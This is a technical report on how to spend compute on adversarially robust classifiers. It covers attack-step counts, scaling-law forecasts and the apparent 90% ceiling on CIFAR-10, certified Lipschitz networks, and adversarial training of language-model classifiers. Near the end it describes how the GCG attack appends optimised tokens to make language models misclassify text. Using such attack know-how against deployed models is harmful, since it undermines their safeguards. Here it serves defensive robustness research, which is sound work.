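The resulting model, ΔCLIP, classifies ImageNet photographs by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, without training on ImageNet labels. Its accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 60.0%, while the best earlier robust CLIP model reached 42.5%. On Stanford Cars, ΔCLIP reached 88.0% and the best earlier model reached 12.7%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP reached 5.0%, and three of the four earlier robust models did better.

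The earlier models started from an ordinary CLIP and were briefly trained adversarially on ImageNet, so they used far less adversarial training compute and much narrower data. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a pod of TPU v4 chips. The result is good evidence for training on broad data at scale, but we can't tell from it whether the short attacks in the first stage helped or hurt.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives some evidence that the kind of data matters even in a small run. A small CLIP model fine-tuned with two attack steps on web images and their captions averaged 35.61% accuracy under attack, and was more robust than models fine-tuned on a slightly larger set of labelled images. However, the radius was only 1/255, where training with a short attack should give nearly as much robustness as training with a longer one.

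### A break-even calculation for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a loss formula that can be used to estimate what a weaker attack has to achieve on CIFAR-10. TRADES takes 2K + 7 passes per image, where K is the number of attack steps, so cutting K from ten to one lets the product of network size and samples triple on the same budget.

Let R be the part of the predicted loss that more compute could remove, at the best split. Substituting the best split into the formula shows that R falls as a power of the budget, with exponent γ = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.117. If a weaker attack lost nothing, the gain in percentage points would be

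$$\text{gain} = 75\,R\left(1 - r^{-\gamma}\right), \qquad r = \frac{27}{2K+7}$$

where 75 converts loss to points of accuracy under 40-step PGD. At the budget of the early-2023 CIFAR-10 record, about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and an FID of 1.65, R is 0.167. The table gives the results (own arithmetic).

| Attack steps K | Training possible, relative to K = 10 | Best network (millions of parameters) | Best number of samples (millions) | Predicted gain (points) |
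|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 93 | 287 | – |
| 5 | 1.59 | 117 | 363 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 133 | 417 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 144 | 454 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 159 | 503 | 1.5 |

If the network stays at 93 million parameters and all the saved compute goes to images, the gain at K = 1 is almost the same, at 1.4 points. A one-step attack is therefore better at this budget only if it lowers robust accuracy by less than about 1.5 points.

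In the tests by Teymourian and colleagues, the best one-step method was 1.9 to 2.2 points less robust than ten-step training on CIFAR-10. That loss exceeds the predicted gain from the extra training by about half a point, so ten steps win. But they trained their networks with the plain loss, under which cutting ten steps to one allows 4.6 times as much training instead of three. If the formula also held for the plain loss, the gain would be about two points and the two attacks would be roughly level (own arithmetic). The plain two-step attack lost 3.9 to 4.5 points on CIFAR-10, far more than the predicted gain of 1.3.

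If generating every image counts against the compute budget, the predicted gain from K = 1 falls to about 1.2 points. The saved compute should then go mostly to a larger network, because a shorter attack doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate each image. The best network size rises from 197 million parameters to about 420 million, while the number of images rises only from 86 million to about 104 million (own estimate).

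FLOPs may also overstate the time saved by a weaker attack. *TAET* (2025), which studies training sets with very uneven class sizes, reports 54 seconds per epoch with five attack steps, 85 with ten, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40. Each epoch therefore takes about 23 seconds plus 6.2 per step. Extrapolating to one step gives 29 seconds, a 2.9-fold saving over ten steps (own arithmetic), close to the threefold saving assumed for TRADES. Robustness in *TAET* kept improving up to 30 steps, so a weak attack probably loses more robustness on such data than on CIFAR-10.

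### Whether the formula holds at lower K

Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps in every run, so their data can't show how the constants depend on K. A weaker attack could add a fixed amount e to the loss, which no amount of training removes. It could also multiply the removable part by some factor m. The weaker attack then wins if

$$R\left(1 - m\,r^{-\gamma}\right) > e$$

If the whole loss of robustness is fixed, at 1.9 to 2.2 points, a larger run becomes less able to make up for the weaker attack as the budget grows, because R shrinks. One step would then win only below a budget of about 0.9 to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is 4% to 15% of the early-2023 record's budget (own arithmetic).

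If the weaker attack instead multiplies the removable loss by a factor m, K = 1 wins at every budget as long as m is below 3^0.117, or 1.14. The networks in Teymourian and colleagues' tests had a much higher loss than the record-setting ones, so a two-point difference between the tested networks corresponds to an m of only about 1.05. One-step training would then win by about a point at the record's budget. This estimate is very rough because it extends the fitted line from loss to accuracy far beyond its data and ignores the difference in training loss. Still, the same two-point difference can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the weaker attack is assumed to affect the loss.

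The loss of robustness may also grow during a long run. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) tracked how often one-step and ten-step attacks succeeded against CIFAR-10 networks during training. The ten-step attack succeeded more often, and the gap widened as training went on, whether the networks were trained with N-FGSM or PGD-10. This suggests that a single step approximates the worst case less well later in training, which is a problem for a plan that uses the saved compute to train for longer. Runs on fresh generated images might behave differently.

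Some evidence is more favorable to one-step attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares one-step with 20-step training against attacks that change only a few pixels. Soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, and a TRADES-style loss greatly narrowed the gap between the two. Bartoldson and colleagues' recipe includes both TRADES and label smoothing, so a one-step attack might lose less there than it did under the plain loss. This is only a reason to test the idea, because sparse attacks are quite different from the attacks used in that recipe.

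### Combining a weak attack with a strong finish

The AdvXL ablation suggests that training mostly with one attack step and finishing with more may be better than using one step throughout. If 90% of the samples used one step and the last 10% used ten, the average would be 10.8 passes per image. The same budget would then allow 2.5 times as much training as ten steps throughout, and the formula predicts a gain of 1.3 points, nearly as much as with one step throughout (own arithmetic). For a net gain, the final stage would only have to recover most of what the weak attack had lost.

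On ImageNet it recovered all of it, but the radius was half that used on CIFAR-10 and the strong attack had three steps. The published AdvXL runs also used one-step training only up to ViT-L, and two steps for larger networks. At 8/255, the first stage would need a method such as N-FGSM to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

No published study appears to vary the number of attack steps, the network size and the number of samples together at equal compute. A first test would need only two networks, each trained with the early-2023 record's compute budget. One would have 93 million parameters and train on 287 million images with ten attack steps, and the other would have about 146 million parameters and train on about 458 million images with the mixed schedule (own arithmetic). A difference of 1.3 points would be easy to detect because it far exceeds the variation between repeated runs of one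 recipe.

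## Predicted returns to further compute and how far to trust them

So far the total budget has been fixed. Whether to raise it depends on how much robustness each further multiple of compute adds. Debenedetti and colleagues in 2023 and Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 estimated this by fitting curves to CIFAR-10 experiments, and both predict slow gains. Their forecasts for the next tenfold increase differ by less than two percentage points, but their forecasts for reaching 90% robust accuracy depend heavily on small details of the fit.

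### A power law from 320 networks

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. The total equals the number of combinations of six choices (own inference):

- four network sizes, from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16;
- the plain adversarial loss or TRADES;
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps;
- ReLU or GELU, two functions that a network can apply to the outputs of its layers;
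- 100 epochs without weight averaging, or 400 epochs with it;
- no generated images, or one million from DDPM.

A regression model made of 50 small decision trees learned from 70% of the networks to predict accuracy under AutoAttack from these settings, and it predicted the other 30% well. The most useful inputs were whether training used generated images, which loss it used and how many parameters the network had. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference without generated images, but with them those choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

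The ranking fits the earlier evidence that generated images are the best first use of compute and that a larger network helps afterwards. The number of attack steps was not among the three most useful inputs, but the ranking doesn't account for how much compute each setting takes. It also can't separate the effect of weight averaging from that of longer training, because the two always changed together. The prediction test was fairly easy because, in a full grid, each held-out network has about eight networks in the training set that differ from it in only one setting (own arithmetic). The test therefore provides little evidence about budgets outside the grid.

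For the forecast, Debenedetti and colleagues divided their range of training compute, which covers two orders of magnitude, into 19 bins. They took the most robust network in each bin and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{\,0.01}$$

where C is the training compute. The fit has an R² of 0.76. The paper describes C as FLOPs, but in single FLOPs the formula would give about 80% for the largest runs, which actually reached about 60%. Counting in trillions of FLOPs gives 61% (own arithmetic). The unit affects only the constant. The predicted return to extra compute depends on the exponent.

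### What an exponent of 0.01 implies

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90%, a factor of 1.5, takes 1.5^(1/0.01) = 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, times the compute.

The published exponent has only one significant digit, so its true value could be from 0.005 to 0.015. The table shows the effect, calculated for this report.

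| Exponent | Accuracy after a tenfold increase from 60% | Compute multiple needed to go from 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 60.7% | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 0.010 | 61.4% | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.015 | 62.1% | 5 × 10¹¹ |

The formula is only useful for short-range forecasts. Rounding changes the predicted gain from a tenfold increase in compute by at most 0.7 points either way, but it changes the compute needed for 90% accuracy by a factor of more than 10²³, because solving for compute puts the small exponent in a denominator. The formula also has no ceiling, so with enough compute it would predict an accuracy above 100%.

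Even those depend on how well the networks were trained. One of the 320 combinations used a recipe that Gowal and colleagues published in 2021, which trains a WideResNet-70-16 with ten-step TRADES on one million generated images for 400 epochs. Gowal and colleagues reported 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%, even though they had compared their own training code with the released code and followed another researcher's advice on reproducing this line of work. They never found the cause of the gap, and suggest that such recipes are sensitive to small changes in their details.

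Under the paper's power law, closing that gap of 3.7 points would take about 375 times the compute (my calculation), which is more than the ratio between the largest and smallest budgets in the experiment. If every network fell short by the same proportion, the exponent would be unaffected. If the larger or longer runs fell short by a larger proportion, the true return to compute would be higher than the exponent of 0.01 suggests.

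A better recipe had already exceeded the power law's prediction. In early 2023, Wang and colleagues set a record by training the same network with the same attack for five times as many samples. Starting from 59.92%, the power law predicts 60.9% for that run, but the run reached 70.69%. Wang and colleagues had also trained this network for 400 epochs with one million images from EDM, a better generator, and reached 65.54%. About half of the 10.8-point gain over 59.92% therefore needed no extra training compute (own arithmetic).

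Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested on one small dataset and have no confidence intervals. Their advice to look for better data as well as more compute has held up better than the curve they used to predict returns to compute.

### Where the 90% ceiling comes from

The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted includes an irreducible loss, so its predicted accuracy levels off. They put the ceiling near 90%, even with an unlimited network and unlimited images of perfect quality. To get from loss to accuracy they used the straight line fitted to their own runs:

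$$\text{ceiling} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.48 = 0.898$$

The 0.48 is Approach 2's irreducible loss at an FID of zero. By my calculation, other versions of the fit give lower ceilings on accuracy under 40-step PGD. The AutoAttack figures would be about a point lower.

| Fit | Quality of generated images | Lowest possible loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 2 | Perfect | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Approach 2, including the small-network runs | Perfect | 0.49 | 89.0% |
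| Approach 3 | Perfect | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Approach 2 | FID 1.65 | 0.56 | 83.7% |
| Approach 3 | FID 1.65 | 0.63 | 79% |

With the best generator in the study (FID 1.65), the ceiling is 79% to 84%. The last row is lower than the paper's summary suggests because the summary leaves out Approach 3's quality term. It lists only an irreducible loss of about 0.55 for images of similar quality. The quality term adds about 0.07 at an FID of 1.65, and more images can't remove it either.

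The last six points of the 90% ceiling therefore come from assuming perfect images. Nobody has trained on such images, the estimated effect of FID comes from only four generators, and FID is an incomplete measure of quality.

The straight line relating accuracy to loss is another weak point. It fits the measured runs closely, but the lowest loss among them was about 0.73, and the ceiling is at 0.48. The line can't hold at every loss, because below 0.34 it would put accuracy above 100%. A network with zero loss labels every image correctly, so the real curve has to flatten and reach 100% there. If it flattens steadily between 0.73 and zero, the accuracy at a loss of 0.48 could be anywhere from 81% to 90% (own arithmetic, assuming that the test loss uses unsmoothed labels), which puts the published ceiling at the top of the range.

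### The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. They equate this to about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 high-end GPUs. The table, calculated for this report from their formulas, gives the predicted accuracy under 40-step PGD at several budgets, each with the best split between parameters and images. The first budget is that of the early-2023 record.

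| Training FLOPs | Approach 2, FID 1.65 | Approach 2, perfect images | Approach 3, perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 71.2% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| 2.1 × 10²¹ | 74.1% | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| 2.1 × 10²² | 76.4% | 81.4% | 79.3% |
| 10²⁵ | 80.2% | 85.7% | 83.1% |
| 10³⁰ | 82.8% | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% | 86.8% |

In Approach 2, each tenfold increase in compute removes 24% of the loss that compute can still remove. With the best current images, the first tenfold increase adds 3.0 points and the next adds 2.3.

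At 10³⁰ FLOPs, the formula recommends 2.8 trillion parameters and 45 trillion images and predicts 88.7%. The prediction never reaches the human figure of 90.46%, which is above the formula's ceiling. The estimate of 10³⁰ is therefore the compute at which the curve comes within about a point of that ceiling, and it depends on the margin chosen. Coming within two points would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, and within half a point about 5 × 10³² (own arithmetic). The practical conclusion is the same for all three margins, since even the smallest estimate is about three million times the compute of the largest run in the study.

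### How far the forecast goes beyond the data

The runs used to fit the formula ranged from 2.3 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs (own arithmetic), about three orders of magnitude, and the forecast extends almost ten orders of magnitude further. Two WideResNet runs test Approach 2 beyond the fitted range. The one trained only on generated images almost exactly matched the prediction, and it probably used about three times the compute of the largest fitted run. The 366-million-parameter network did about a point better than predicted, but even that run used less than six times the compute of the largest fitted run.

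The forecast also extrapolates to far more images per parameter than the fit covered. No run in the Approach 2 fit, which excluded the small-network runs, had more than 1.7 images per parameter, whereas the recommended run at 10³⁰ FLOPs has 16 (own arithmetic). Adding the excluded runs back barely changes the ceiling, as the table of ceilings shows, but the formula's shape fitted those runs worst. The 79-million-parameter network is somewhat reassuring because it saw 4.4 samples per parameter and did better than predicted.

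The three approaches also differ on whether there is a limit to what more compute can achieve. Approach 1 fits a plain power law, with no irreducible term, to the lowest loss at each budget. For images from the generator PFGM++, with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs. Approach 2 predicts that the loss for those images cannot fall below 0.56 with any amount of compute. Converted to accuracy, the predictions at 10²⁵ FLOPs are 88% for Approach 1, 80% for Approach 2 and 79% for Approach 3. If Approach 1's power law continued to 10³⁰ FLOPs, its loss would be about 0.33, which the straight line used to convert loss to accuracy would put at just over 100% (own estimate).

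That last figure is impossible, so Approach 1 must fail somewhere, but the runs can't show where because a curve that will level off and one that won't are nearly the same over the measured range. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the results of all three approaches as similar. All three do give similar advice, which is to train smaller networks on more images, but only Approaches 2 and 3 have a limit, because their formulas include a constant term.

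All of these runs used WideResNets, ten attack steps, TRADES and a radius of 8/255. The irreducible loss is specific to that setup, and a different attack, loss function or architecture could raise or lower it.

### Lessons from refitting Chinchilla

Bartoldson and colleagues took their fitting procedure from the Chinchilla study of language models, so the errors later found in that study are relevant here. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original runs from a published figure and refitted the same formula. Their estimate of the irreducible loss was 1.82 rather than 1.69, and their exponent for data was 0.366 rather than 0.285. The original values implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, but the Chinchilla study recommended about 20, which is consistent with the new values.

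The main cause was that the original code averaged the error over all runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the study's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding the published data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Bartoldson and colleagues don't say whether they averaged or summed. In their Approach 3, the fitted constants A = 6.0, B = 7,000.0 and κ = 0.6 all match values in the grid from which the optimiser started. This could mean that the optimiser stopped too early, that the starting values were good guesses, or that B hardly affected the fit. The match is therefore a reason to rerun the fit, but it doesn't prove an error. The constants in Approach 2 did move away from their starting points.

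If the irreducible loss in Approach 2 were off by the same 7% as in the Chinchilla fit, the accuracy ceiling would be 87% or 92% instead of 90%. The compute needed for a given accuracy would change far more. With perfect images, Approach 2 predicts 85% accuracy at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If the loss at the early-2023 record's budget is held fixed, a 7% lower irreducible loss reduces that to about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and a 7% higher one raises it to about 4 × 10²⁶ (own arithmetic).

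A few runs can also change the fitted constants a lot. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Putting them back raised the irreducible loss again, to 1.89, and increased the constant B sixfold, with a standard error about five times B. In the adversarial study, the main constants in Approach 2 come from 40 runs on images from one generator, and excluding small networks leaves only 28 (own arithmetic). Five constants fitted to 28 runs should have wide uncertainty intervals, but the paper doesn't report any.

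Anyone who calculates those intervals should refit every resampled set of runs from scratch. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* reports that the common shortcut of starting each refit from the solution already found reproduces the implausibly narrow interval of the original Chinchilla fit.

The basic Chinchilla advice has survived this scrutiny. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found three ways to read the published model sizes, which differ by up to 15%, but all three give about 20 tokens per parameter and similar constants. The fit changed substantially only under deliberate distortions. For example, adding a fixed number of parameters to every model raised the fitted irreducible loss from 1.57 to 1.90. WideResNet sizes are not ambiguous, so the small number of runs and the length of the extrapolation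 are bigger concerns for adversarial training.

### CIFAR-10 records since the forecast

In RobustBench's April 2026 ranking, the 366-million-parameter network of Bartoldson and colleagues is still first, at 73.71%. The table lists the main results leading up to it and a later result missing from the ranking. All figures are accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, or under a slightly stronger mixture of attacks.

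| Year | Accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | PGD training |
| 2019 | 53.08% | TRADES |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 500,000 unlabelled web images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 with web images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million images from EDM |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Modified WideResNet |
| 2024 | 73.71% | Better split and a larger budget |
| 2025 | 74.97% | Vision transformer |

The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). Its ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters and was trained for 10,000 epochs on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images. The figure in the row appears to be the highest published for this test (one of the paper's tables gives 74.94%), though nobody seems to have checked it independently. Such checks can lower a score. The modified network's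 score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, and RobustBench lists another network with the same modification that scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under an attack designed for that network. The transformer doesn't have this modification, so there is less reason to expect a similar drop.

This result is a useful test of the forecast because it comes from a different architecture. Training speed suggests that the ViT-L/2 run took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a third more than the largest WideResNet run. For a WideResNet with the same budget and image quality, Approach 2 predicts about 72.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, or perhaps 73.7% with real images in the mixture (own estimate). The transformer scored one to two points higher, even though it saw each generated image about eight times and the formula assumes each image is new.

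The same holds for the smaller ViT-B/2 at a lower budget. After 2,000 epochs, it reached 71.31% using 44% less compute per image than the WideResNet-70-16, which reached 70.69% on the same images. However, ViT-B/2 needed the Lion optimiser and trained poorly with the usual stochastic gradient descent, while a WideResNet did about equally well with either. Wu, Song and colleagues also seem to have chosen some settings based on AutoAttack accuracy on the test set, which may have raised the transformers' scores slightly.

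Wu, Song and colleagues also report how their transformers improved with more compute:

| Network | Epochs | Compute relative to the first row (own estimate) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 74.94% |

Tripling the epochs raised accuracy slightly more than enlarging the network at about the same compute. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points from the first row to the last, and Approach 2 predicts a gain of 3.7 for a 16-fold increase in compute from the first row's budget (own arithmetic). The WideResNets of Bartoldson and colleagues gained 2.1 points between the 79-million-parameter run and the largest one, which used 6.6 times the compute; the predicted gain was 2.4. Results from two architectures therefore support a return of 2.5 to 3 points for ten times the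 compute, for budgets between about 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The formula has no term for the transformer's advantage, which moved the whole curve up.

### Whether people do better than 90%

To explain the apparent 90% ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues propose that attacks at 8/255 sometimes change a 32-pixel image so much that its original label no longer fits. To test this, they asked three members of their research team and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The three people then classified the clean versions. Each answer included a rating of low or high confidence.

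People classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly (own arithmetic), and on average their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%. GPT-4 classified about 44% of the attacked images correctly, which gives a full-test-set accuracy of 85.31% on the same assumption.

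The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because a picture of a horse, for example, now looked like a dog. The rest did not clearly show anything. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

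The study gives good evidence that some attacked images no longer match their labels and that a score of 100% is the wrong target. Its evidence for a limit of 90% is much weaker, because three colleagues who know CIFAR-10 well are a small and unusual sample, and GPT-4's answers depend on the prompt. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 performed about 5% better when the prompt mentioned possible attacks.

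People also made mistakes on the clean versions of these images, so some of their errors have nothing to do with the attack. Those mistakes account for three or four of the 9.5 points between 90.46% and 100% (own arithmetic). The untested assumption that people would score perfectly on the other 7,371 images pushes the estimate up instead.

The comparison is also uneven, because AutoAttack searched for perturbations that fool the network, while the people only saw the resulting images. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the figures do not measure people's accuracy against an attack aimed at them, which would presumably be lower. AutoAttack would also produce different images for a different network, so the list of 727 depends partly on the network attacked.

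Human accuracy also does not set a limit for classifiers. A network's prediction counts as correct if it matches the original label under attack, even if people can no longer recognize the object. No classifier can be right on both of two images with different labels if the same altered image lies within the attack radius of each, but the study did not look for such cases. The agreement between 90.46% for people and 89.8% from the formula is therefore weak support for the ceiling, especially since other reasonable versions of the calculation give ceilings from 81% to 92%.

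## Whether the same split holds for other data, models and guarantees

The CIFAR-10 experiments support two separate claims about dividing a training budget. As the budget grows, the best number of parameters and the best number of images grow at nearly the same rate. At the budget of the early-2023 record, the best network is smaller than the record-holding one and trains on more images. Both claims come from one family of networks, one attack and one small dataset. Testing them elsewhere requires a grid of runs that vary network size and the number of images independently, with the compute measured for each run.

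### ImageNet and vision transformers

There appears to be no published fit of this kind for ImageNet or for vision transformers, including in 2025 and 2026. The AdvXL runs on ImageNet cover a wide range of compute, but network size, dataset, image width and attack steps mostly change together, so the exponents can't be estimated separately from these runs. The vision transformers that Wu, Song and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 come in only two sizes. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) varies the number of training images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but it always uses a ViT-B/16 and trains only the attention matrices in its last layer, so its results can't show how large a network to train.

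The exponents could easily differ on other data. In the CIFAR-10 fit they are 0.24 for network size and 0.23 for images, so a tenfold larger budget calls for increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. If the exponents on ImageNet were, hypothetically, 0.30 and 0.20, the same budget increase would call for a network 2.5 times as large and four times as many images.

In the ConvNeXt experiments on ImageNet, a larger network worked better than a longer run. The longer run repeated the same images, so the comparison doesn't show what new images would have added, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the CIFAR-10 advice.

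### When the robustness is proved

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack shows only that four particular attacks failed. Certified training produces a network for which a short calculation proves that no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. One way to do this is to limit how sensitive the network is to its input. Let g(x) be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes. The network is 1-Lipschitz if

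$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le \|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs, where the double bars with a subscript 2 denote ordinary straight-line length. The scores then never move further than the image does. A perturbation can push the top score down and another score up at the same time, so the gap between them can shrink by at most √2 times the perturbation's length. The predicted class y is therefore safe against every perturbation shorter than

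$$\frac{g_y(x)-\max_{c\neq y} g_c(x)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which this number exceeds the chosen radius.

The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, so the top score has to exceed the second-highest by about 0.2. This radius limits the total length of the perturbation, while the 8/255 in earlier sections limits the change to each value. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation about 12 times as long as the certified radius allows (own arithmetic). Certified accuracies therefore can't be compared with AutoAttack results.

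This kind of training involves no attacks, so the budget doesn't include attack steps and is divided among network size, the number of images and the number of passes. But the constraint itself adds compute. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of ten years of such networks, that the most common designs recompute the constrained weights in every forward pass and differentiate through that calculation in every backward pass.

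In Prach and Lampert's fixed-compute runs on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose about five points each time the number of images doubled. They found that accuracy depended on the number of images in the same way on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Together, the results from the three datasets form an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near chance with very few images, rises steadily with the logarithm of their number, and levels off as it approaches 100%. A convolutional network and a plain fully connected one performed about equally well after long training.

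Prach and Lampert offer a simple reason for the logarithm. If only the few training images most similar to a test image affect its classification, the nth image added to the training set has a chance proportional to 1/n of being among them. The sum of these chances grows as the logarithm of n.

### Why certified networks need so many images

A constructed example shows that robust training can need an extreme amount of data. Each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are random values of +1 or −1, and an unknown rule assigns a label to every combination. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can always be right by using only the sign of the last number. An attacker can set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each combination separately.

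For a training set of n inputs, Prach and Lampert choose d to be log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. With 50,000 inputs, d is 23 and there are about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training set covers at most 1.2%. Any classifier can only guess on the others, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6% (own arithmetic). A larger network or more epochs wouldn't help, because the training set holds no information about the missing combinations. The number of examples needed grows as 2^d in this problem, compared with roughly √d in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues.

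CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure, though real images are not as difficult. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on subsets of these components.

| Components kept | Share of variance, % | Test accuracy of an ordinary network, % | Certified robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
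| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The components after the 512th hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy from them alone. They are too small for a robust classifier to rely on, and removing them lowers certified accuracy by just one percentage point.

After 3,000 epochs without augmentation, the 1-Lipschitz networks classified almost all of the training images with certificates but did much worse on the test set, so lack of capacity was not the limit in these experiments. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to become useful once the number of images grows by a few orders of magnitude.

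### How far the five points per doubling extend

Certified accuracy is 62% with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If each further doubling of the training set added five points, accuracy would pass 100% after eight doublings, so the gain per doubling has to shrink before the set reaches 12.8 million images (own arithmetic).

The gain per doubling of the data seems to shrink much sooner with generated images. Prach and Lampert also trained on up to a million of them, this time letting compute grow with the dataset. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually faded for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. They suggest the quality of the generated images may be part of the reason. The best 1-Lipschitz network they cite, which others trained with a million generated images and a more careful design, reached 78.1%. Brau and colleagues report that generated images added up to eight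 points in that work. At five points per doubling, going from 50,000 images to just over a million would have added about 22 points (own arithmetic).

Adversarial training shows a similar decline. By my calculation, each doubling of the number of generated images in Wang and colleagues' fixed-compute runs added about two points between 50,000 and 500,000 images, and about 0.2 points between one million and 50 million.

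Certified training therefore supports the broad advice to train on new images before making more passes over the same ones, and to enlarge the network when new images stop helping, but it gives no exponents to compare with those from CIFAR-10 adversarial training. It also can't use the switch to vision transformers that raised accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

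Saving compute can also weaken the guarantee. Some methods estimate a layer's sensitivity with a repeated calculation that approaches the true value from below. Stopping early saves compute but underestimates the sensitivity, which makes the certified radius too large.

### Small and large language models at equal compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), is the largest study to vary model size under adversarial training on data other than images. They turned pretrained language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. Their adversarially trained models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family and from 0.5 to 7 billion in the Qwen2.5 family.

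The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. It uses the gradient to find promising single-token replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified examples that the model misclassifies after the attack.

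Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs to reach a given attack success rate. At equal compute, the smaller models were more robust because they could complete many more rounds.

That agrees in direction with the CIFAR-10 advice to train a smaller network on more data. But on CIFAR-10 each budget has a best size, and networks well below it lose accuracy, whereas Howe and colleagues ranked the sizes without identifying a best one. Their tasks were also easy for small models, which probably helps explain why small size did so little harm. Even the 7.6-million-parameter model classified 98% of clean messages correctly on the spam task.

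The models also differ in pretraining, since the CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights and every Pythia model had already trained on about 300 billion tokens. The comparison leaves out pretraining compute. Including it would favour small models even more, because larger models need more compute to train on the same number of tokens.

Some of the paper's other comparisons seem to favour large models because the compute budget grows with model size. Larger models were harder to attack after each model received adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as its pretraining. That share is roughly 850 times as many FLOPs for the largest Pythia model as for the smallest (own arithmetic).

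Larger models had an advantage against attacks they hadn't trained on. When the added tokens came 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning. Someone who expects unfamiliar attacks might therefore choose a larger model than the equal-compute results suggest.

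Howe and colleagues also let the attacker's compute grow, which the CIFAR-10 benchmarks do not. On the spam task, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the compute. This held at every model size they studied, though the attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models.

### Models that never trained on attacks

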